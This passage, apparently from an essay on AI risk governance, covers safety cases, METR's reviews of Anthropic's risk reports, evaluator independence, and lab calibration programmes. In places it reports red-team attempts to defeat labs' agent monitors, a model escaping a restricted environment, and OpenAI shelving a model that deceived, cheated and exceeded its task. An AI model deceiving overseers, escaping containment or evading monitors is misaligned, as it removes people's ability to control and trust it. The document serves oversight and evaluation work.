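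In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but proposed calling them "risk cases" to change what people looked for when preparing them.

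Barrett and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by assigning some people to find defeaters. They recommend including people from outside the company, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. This brings safety cases closer to what Leveson wanted. It also resembles a premortem, except that the challengers attack a written argument instead of imagining how a plan failed.

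Appointing a challenger does not ensure that the claim gets tested. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. A developer can check whether its challengers are more diligent by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. If the challengers find six of ten planted errors, they have probably missed a substantial share of the real ones too, and a larger share if the real errors are harder to spot.

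Some of the most important reasons a claim may be false are mundane. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August 2026 risk report. Tests of how well the filters worked could not have revealed the problem, so someone had to ask whether the filters were switched on everywhere.

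In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It also began requiring a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Leveson's objection applies here too, so the value of these reviews will depend on whether the reviewers try to break the argument and can delay a model if they succeed.

### A true conclusion with inadequate evidence

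Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for particular safety claims. METR, which ran the developer productivity trials, reviews parts of these reports. METR's *Updates* list five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

METR's May 2026 review shows that a reviewer can find weaknesses in the evidence for a claim even when the claim is probably true. Anthropic had argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up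 research before automating it completely.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results. Someone who scored only the claim's outcome would give Anthropic full credit, but the review shows that Anthropic was more confident than its published evidence justified. That matters for the next claim it makes on similar evidence.

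### The August 2026 reviews

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed the part of the report on misalignment in October and the part on automated research in November.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any of METR's conclusions.

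Reviewers who see only a written report can check whether its conclusions follow from the stated facts and whether the argument omits an important possibility. They cannot find facts that the company left out or did not know, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from people who have inspected the systems.

METR had far more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

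Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how Anthropic defines the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, plausibly explains the increase.

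Anthropic's public wording made the company seem well below the threshold of a twofold speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that wording with METR's account of the private version. In public, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

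The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how uncertain Anthropic was. If the central estimate is just below 2 and errors in either direction are equally likely, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is almost half. Anthropic expected its estimate to be too high, so the probability it assigned was presumably lower, though still high enough to call "plausible". Someone who read only "not yet" could easily have assumed the probability was close to zero. A public statement can therefore be overprecise even when the people who made the estimate were suitably unsure.

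Anthropic was less definite by the autumn. Cotra reports that, in its filing to go public, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

Part of this disagreement comes from how people measure the speed-up. METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of a benchmark index developed by Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'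 models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. This matters because the policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate.

A threshold of "twice as fast" isn't enough to settle such a case. Anthropic would also have to specify the index, the earlier period and how likely it must be that the speed-up has reached 2 before the threshold counts as met. If a 30% probability is enough, the company could have met the threshold in July while still believing that its speed-up was probably below 2.

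### Working inside the company

METR gained this access in stages. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also test the model for ten working days. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

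On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but that outsiders could study the information and publish their conclusions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators.

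METR had already started work at Anthropic on 12 August. It stayed until 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. According to Brinsa, Anthropic provided internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models but could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
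|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | information from Anthropic and ten working days with the model | could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Assessment of research speed-up, November 2026 | eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

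The evaluators with the most access could publish the smallest share of the evidence that had convinced them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could say where it had relied on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

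Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds as the company. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

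Readers have to judge a conclusion like this as they would an expert's forecast, by asking how often the expert has been right and which way any bias would run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, claims that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, their finding is more credible, because they were not just confirming what they already believed. But they had also been wrong about the pace of progress shortly before, which is a reason not to trust the figure of two too much.

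Outsiders can also correct for insiders' impressions of their own productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and did not use it as a measure of the company's progress. The staff may still have been roughly right about their own speed. Cotra estimates that researchers may need to work about ten times as fast to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power and good new ideas become harder to find.

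### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised this kind of access in September and compared it to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR could still publish its findings or report that Anthropic had ended its access, but it could not compel the company to produce a document or delay a model.

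Gyges also questions METR's ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

The financial objections are harder to assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers worth millions of dollars. METR used most of the free model use Anthropic provided for this assessment to analyse data. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme that received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove. METR announced in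 August that it had raised about $71 million in six months, so it probably does not depend on free model use to survive, but the size of that sum does not resolve the objection about donors who own part of the company under review.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR may meet the financial part, but it is doubtful that it meets the operational part. An organisation whose most important work requires access to a few companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if none of them pays it.

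METR's criticisms are the best evidence of its independence. It reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, had not supported its February conclusion, and may have crossed a threshold it claimed not to have reached. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left these out. But METR also agreed, in both reviews of the research sections, that the risk of catastrophe was low. If the risk was low, an honest reviewer and a timid one would both have said so. The test of independence will come when an evaluator believes that a valuable model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

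Gyges's point about numbers holds regardless of METR's motives. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, and two and a half people working for eleven weeks can inspect only a small part of what a company that size does. More staff would help, and so would a second evaluator with different funders and friends. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let outsiders see the redacted evidence without the company's consent.

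Even a fully independent evaluator needs a definite claim to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An AI evaluator who finds a risk to be "low" is therefore mostly reporting a judgement, whereas a financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules.

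Independence matters less when outsiders attack a system directly. In March 2026 a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October METR published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both cases. If the company can reproduce an attack, it doesn't matter who found it or what connections they have. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because readers need to know how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and whether they wanted to succeed.

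### When the two sides work together

Critics and defenders of a claim can also design the test together. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree decide in advance what evidence would help settle the question, and then collect it. In a study published in 2001, Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, and Ralph Hertwig tested whether people reason better about probability when they think in frequencies, such as "how many out of 100". Barbara Mellers served as arbiter. The experiments narrowed the disagreement, but Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted some of the results differently.

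Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The 22 participants included a concerned group of specialists and a sceptical group of mostly superforecasters. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants examined each other's arguments and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

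One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They forecast that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups differed more about what would happen after 2030, and about how much evidence an unprecedented claim requires, than about what would happen by 2030. They also concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned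 group 40%. Much of the dispute about 2100 was therefore about how soon such harm could happen and how extreme it would be.

The groups in the larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not converge either, so discussion alone is unlikely to correct overconfidence about the largest risks. The two estimates in the smaller study differ by a factor of about 170, so at least one must be far from what the evidence supports, but the participants' confidence does not show which one.

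Adversarial collaboration is more promising for claims that people can test soon. Suppose a company gives its new filter a 90% chance of surviving a month of expert attacks, and a critic gives it 30%. They agree on the attackers, the budget, the rules and a neutral judge, so neither side can later dismiss the result by calling the attackers too weak or the rules unfair. If the filter survives, the company's Brier score is 0.01 and the critic's is 0.49. If it fails, the company scores 0.81 and the critic 0.09. One result would not prove that either side is well calibrated, but ten such tests on different safeguards would begin to show whose confidence to trust, even if the two sides never agreed about extinction.

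## Running a calibration programme in a lab and acting on the results

A joint test with a critic settles one disputed claim at a time, but most of a lab's claims, which appear in evaluation reports, launch reviews and plans for experiments, never reach a critic. A calibration programme is a routine for recording and scoring these claims. No AI company seems to have published a year of results from a full programme, so any design has to combine steps that other organisations have tried with steps that are still guesswork.

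### One year of a programme

Suppose a lab has 12 research and safety teams. In January it appoints a registrar, whose pay does not depend on launches, to record the teams' claims and help word them so that they can be scored. From February to November, each team enters two claims a month. A claim might come from an evaluation ("outside testers will find a way past the filter within 30 days"), a launch ("we will have to withdraw this feature within 90 days") or an experiment ("the new method will halve the rate of false reports"). The registrar picks one of the two from the team's own documents, because a team that chooses all its own claims can avoid the awkward ones.

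At least two people on the team privately give each claim a probability before anyone sees a result, and the registrar locks the entries. At the deadline, someone from another team who hasn't seen the probabilities decides what happened. Every quarter the registrar reports the scores by team and type of claim, and the teams discuss their worst misses. In December the lab works out how far off its stated probabilities have been and chooses which of next year's decisions will use corrected figures. The lab can add a short training course, an internal prediction market or an outside reviewer at any point.

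Medical research shows why the type of claim matters. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares the probabilities that the leaders of clinical trials gave for their own trials with what happened:

| Forecast | Average probability | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the trial's main outcome | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
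| Recruiting enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The trial leaders were too optimistic by 16 points about the science and by 59 points about the schedule. A combined score would not have shown this difference, and a single correction based on it would have been too strong for claims about the science and too weak for claims about the schedule. An AI lab may find a similar gap between claims that a safeguard will work and claims that it will be ready by launch.

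### Where people already keep score

US weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) concludes from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters can give reliable probabilities. They answer the same kind of question every day, learn the answer quickly and can't influence the weather. A forecaster who makes one forecast a day has 365 outcomes after a year, while a lab that launches a model every month has 12. Short experiments are the closest a lab can get to that daily feedback, so the programme should include many forecasts about them, even though launches matter more.

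Feedback alone may not help. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* compared 34 trainee doctors who received feedback with 35 who did not. The feedback made no detectable difference to their overall calibration. Those who received it were less confident than the others when their diagnoses were right, but about as confident when they were wrong.

Intelligence analysis is closer to AI safety work because the questions vary and the answers can take months. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit had made over about six years. Subject experts decided how each had turned out. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. In Murphy's decomposition, this good score is the sum of uncertainty (0.240) and calibration error (0.016),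 minus discrimination (0.182).

The analysts were mainly underconfident, by about 7.6 points on average. Their underconfidence was greater on questions that mattered more to policymakers and on harder questions, the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts follow a professional norm of caution. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found underconfidence in those it could score. It found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

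These results show that an organisation can score complicated judgements and may be surprised by the direction of the error. Because the researchers scored the forecasts afterwards, the results do not show that scoring made the analysts better.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publicly grades its own predictions. Its authors publish about ten each year, never edit the wording, and give a one-line reason for each verdict. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 57% if each partial hit counts as half. The partial hit category allows generous grading, as the authors acknowledge, and it made up half of the latest ten verdicts.

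We can't tell from the record whether the authors were overconfident, because they attached no probabilities to their predictions. Getting 48% right would be impressive if each prediction had seemed 30% likely, but poor if each had seemed 80% likely. Outside forecasters once estimated how many would be judged true. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 forecasters expected the authors to judge about four of that year's predictions true, and the authors judged five true. The authors could attach their own probabilities to the State of AI Report's open predictions about 2027, such as the prediction that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its original instance has been shut down.

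The authors still learned from reviewing their misses, which were more often errors of timing than of direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A lab that finds the same pattern should predict later dates instead of lowering its confidence in everything.

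| Step | What people have tried | What remains a guess for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Record probabilities before the result | routine in weather forecasting; OpenAI did it for 20 faults in one model | whether staff will be candid when a number could stop a launch |
| Have someone else resolve the claim | subject experts did this for intelligence forecasts | whether colleagues will judge each other strictly |
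| Score by type of claim | researchers did this for clinical trials | whether a lab has enough claims of each type |
| Correct the probabilities | researchers did this for old intelligence forecasts | whether one year's correction suits the next year's models |
| Base decisions on corrected figures | little direct evidence | whether the decisions improve |

### How many claims it takes

Suppose a lab wants to know whether claims it makes with 90% confidence really come true only 80% of the time. It needs about 70 independent claims. The lab would conclude that 90% was too high if 12 or more of the 70 failed. If the true rate were 90%, that would happen about 4% of the time. If it were 80%, it would happen about 77% of the time. Smaller errors take many more claims, and so do errors about rare events:

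| Claimed | True | Independent claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success | 70% success | about 20 |
| 90% success | 80% success | about 70 |
| 90% success | 85% success | about 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of harm | 1 in 100 chance of harm | about 300 |

Claims about the same model tend to fail together, which raises the number:

claims needed = independent claims needed × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of claims about each model and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With five claims per model and a correlation of 0.25, the lab needs 140 claims instead of 70.

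The 12 teams will enter 240 claims in ten months, but some will be impossible to settle. In the study by Mandel and Barnes, about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because analysts had not defined the event clearly enough. If the lab loses the same share, it will have 192 claims left. If average confidence is about 80% and the claims are independent, the lab could then detect overconfidence of at least about seven points across all teams. For a single team, with 16 claims, it could detect only a gap of at least about 25 points.

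The lab should not rank its teams after one year. If it tests 12 well-calibrated teams separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look overconfident. The lab can use team scores to decide where to look for a problem, but they are too noisy to use for setting bonuses.

### Correcting the stated probabilities

Once a lab knows that its probabilities are too extreme, it can correct them without asking anyone to think differently. It multiplies their log-odds by a factor below 1, which moves the probabilities towards 50%, whereas extremizing uses a factor above 1. To find the factor, the lab tries a range of values on its past claims and keeps the one that would have given the best log score. It should then check the factor on claims it didn't use to choose it.

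With a factor of 0.6, a stated 90% becomes 79%. A stated 1% has log-odds of −4.60, which becomes −2.76, or about 6%.

The intelligence analysts needed the opposite correction. Mandel and Barnes found that a factor of 2.2 worked best, cutting the typical calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.2. They fitted and tested the factor on the same forecasts, which overstates the improvement, though probably not by much with only one factor and 1,514 forecasts. A lab that had assumed its analysts were overconfident and applied a factor of 0.6 would have made their calibration worse.

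This correction makes probabilities better calibrated but adds no knowledge. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, people who classified medical images were right 68.7% of the time before a similar correction and 68.2% afterwards, although their calibration changed considerably. Multiplying a team's log-odds won't help it tell safe releases from risky ones if it can't already.

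Rare disasters are where a correction matters most and where it is least reliable. With 192 independent claims, an estimated factor of 0.6 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. That matters little for ordinary claims and a great deal for extreme ones:

| Stated probability | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.6 | Factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| 1% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 630 |
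| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

Even a precisely estimated factor may not apply to very small probabilities. The past claims mostly had probabilities between perhaps 5% and 95%, so they don't show that the same factor holds at one in a million. The errors also have different causes: a researcher may say 90% instead of 80% out of general self-assurance, while an estimate of one in a million usually comes from an argument and goes wrong when the argument leaves something out.

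A factor above 1 is especially dangerous here. The analysts' 2.2 would turn a 1% risk of disaster into about one in 25,000. When Mandel and Barnes rounded their corrected forecasts to the unit's scale, a stated 10% became zero. No safety team should report a 10% risk as zero, though doing so may be reasonable when summarising geopolitical forecasts. For rare harms, the lab should estimate the chance that its argument is flawed, without applying the fitted factor.

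### From a doubtful number to a decision

Better numbers help only if they can change what the lab does. For harms that it can price, the lab can use a simple rule. It should delay if

chance of harm × share of the risk that delay removes × cost of harm > cost of delay

Suppose a month's delay costs $10 million, a serious data leak would cost $200 million including the harm to customers, and a month of extra work would prevent the leak. The lab should delay if the chance of a leak is above 5%. The team estimates 3%, so the lab would release. But if the team's record shows that the log-odds of its estimates should be multiplied by 0.6, the corrected estimate is 11% and the lab should delay. If the extra month would remove only a third of that risk, the expected saving is about $7 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the lab should release or find work that would remove more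 of the risk.

When a harm is too large to price, the lab can set a limit on its probability. The lab also has to allow for errors in measuring how close a model is to being dangerous. Suppose a model would become dangerous once it could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. In 20 earlier comparisons, the lab's own test understated the score that outside experts later got from the model by at most 12 percentage points. Scores can also rise 10 points between tests. The lab should then tighten its safeguards when a model scores 38% on the lab's test (60 − 12 − 10). If the next model resembles the earlier ones, there is still about a 1 in 21 chance that the test will understate its score by more than 12 points.

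A threshold set at the danger point can take effect too late. OpenAI's policy was to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that after the break-in at Hugging Face, outside experts asked whether the company had already passed that point. OpenAI has also acted before reaching a threshold. It tightened its controls in June 2026 as its models approached the top level for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

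Staged release limits the damage if the estimate is wrong. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 sessions, and the lab plans to serve ten million. A full release would cause about 1,000 faults. A first stage of 30,000 sessions would cause about three and have a 95% chance of revealing at least one, if the lab can recognise the fault. Staged release works poorly against harms that take months to appear, attackers who wait until the full release, and disasters that must not happen even once.

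When OpenAI restored the internal model that had posted results publicly, it did so in stages. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when a monitor pauses a session, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue. Because the user wants the task finished, they may be too willing to let it continue. A calibration programme could record how sure the user was that each alert was false, then have someone else check a sample of the alerts.

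It also helps to decide in advance what happens if nobody knows whether an alert is real. A lab could, for example, halt the work whenever staff can't show within a set time that an alert is false. Without such a rule, work continues by default while people argue.

### What too much caution costs

Underconfidence can be expensive too. Suppose a team with the analysts' habits puts the chance of the $200 million leak at 8%. A correction factor of 2.2 would lower this to about 0.5%, so the $10 million delay would save less than $1 million in expected losses. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of those security measures may be well worth it, but a lab can't tell which ones if it treats every doubt as a reason to stop.

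Delay may also shift risk elsewhere. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause, arguing that the world is less safe if one lab stops while its rivals continue. This could be true, and it also suits a company that wants to keep going. A lab that relies on the argument should record it as a forecast, such as a 70% chance that a rival will release a comparable model with weaker safeguards within two months.

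Too many false alarms can make a monitor useless. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a serious problem, and a monitor flags 95% of these but also 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it will raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 5,000 hours, and staff who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false will start to dismiss them. A stricter setting that flags 80% of the problems and one harmless session in 2,000 would raise 80 true alarms and 500 false ones. Although this setting flags 15 fewer problems, staff may catch more problems overall because they have time to review the alarms.

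*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that indiscriminate warnings against overconfidence will mainly produce underconfidence, and make intelligence reports less useful by filling them with excessive uncertainty. A lab should therefore find out whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident before telling them to adjust.

### How programmes fail

Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons: analysts resist using numbers, nobody routinely follows up the outcomes, and people may fear what a scorecard would show.

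Once a programme starts, it can fill up with easy questions. The team in the first section that gave 20 claims a 90% probability each and got 14 right had a Brier score of 0.25. If it adds 50 nearly certain claims, gives them 99% each and gets them all right, its score falls to 0.07, slightly better than the intelligence analysts', but the team has learned nothing about its hard claims. The registrar can prevent this by choosing some of the claims and comparing each team with an outsider who answers the same questions.

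People may also hedge in private. A researcher might write 95% in a launch document but tell a friend 80%. Collecting each person's probability before the team discusses the question makes such differences easier to detect, but only if managers don't punish people for giving lower numbers.

Rewards for launching can easily outweigh a scoring rule's penalty for misreporting. Suppose an engineer believes that a serious fault has an 8% chance but writes 2% to get the launch approved. The understatement adds only (0.08 − 0.02)² = 0.0036 to the engineer's expected Brier score. If the lab paid $10,000 per point, the engineer would expect to lose $36. No plausible payment for accuracy can match a launch bonus, so the person who supplies the estimate should not earn the bonus.

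Staff may avoid recording estimates for fear of legal disclosure, though this worry is more plausible than documented. An engineer who writes "8% chance of a data leak" may imagine a lawyer reading it aloud after the leak. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under European and Californian law, so staff at such a company might reasonably wonder which of their estimates a regulator will see. The lab should decide who can read the record and how long to keep it before the programme starts, because changing those rules after an incident would look like concealment.

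### The complaints of 2026

Several people who left AI companies in 2026 said that pressure to launch was overriding care. David Robinson was the best placed of them to judge, having helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) adds that he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, so his complaint was more about how the company works than about its people.

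OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Five days before Robinson's essay appeared, for example, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

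The decision is evidence for OpenAI's side, because the company stopped a valuable launch over a test result. But even a fairly careless company might have shelved a model that failed so clearly, eight days after another of its models had escaped a restricted environment. Outsiders also don't know how many models with less obvious faults OpenAI has released. Robinson's objection would stand even if OpenAI shelved every model that failed its tests, because he was criticising a method that relies on finding failures after they happen.

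The same caution applies to the resignations. Axios lists four other people who recently left senior ethics, safety or alignment posts at OpenAI, but people leave jobs for many reasons, and those who stay because they think a company is careful rarely publish essays saying so. Robinson had unusually good access, which makes his account more credible than a count of departures, but neither he nor OpenAI gave probabilities that anyone could score.

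OpenAI could collect these forecasts through its existing Preparedness Framework, under which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations. The group could attach a probability of serious faults to each recommendation, and someone outside the launch team could record what followed. The company could then see whether launches its leaders approved against the group's advice went worse than the group or the leaders expected.
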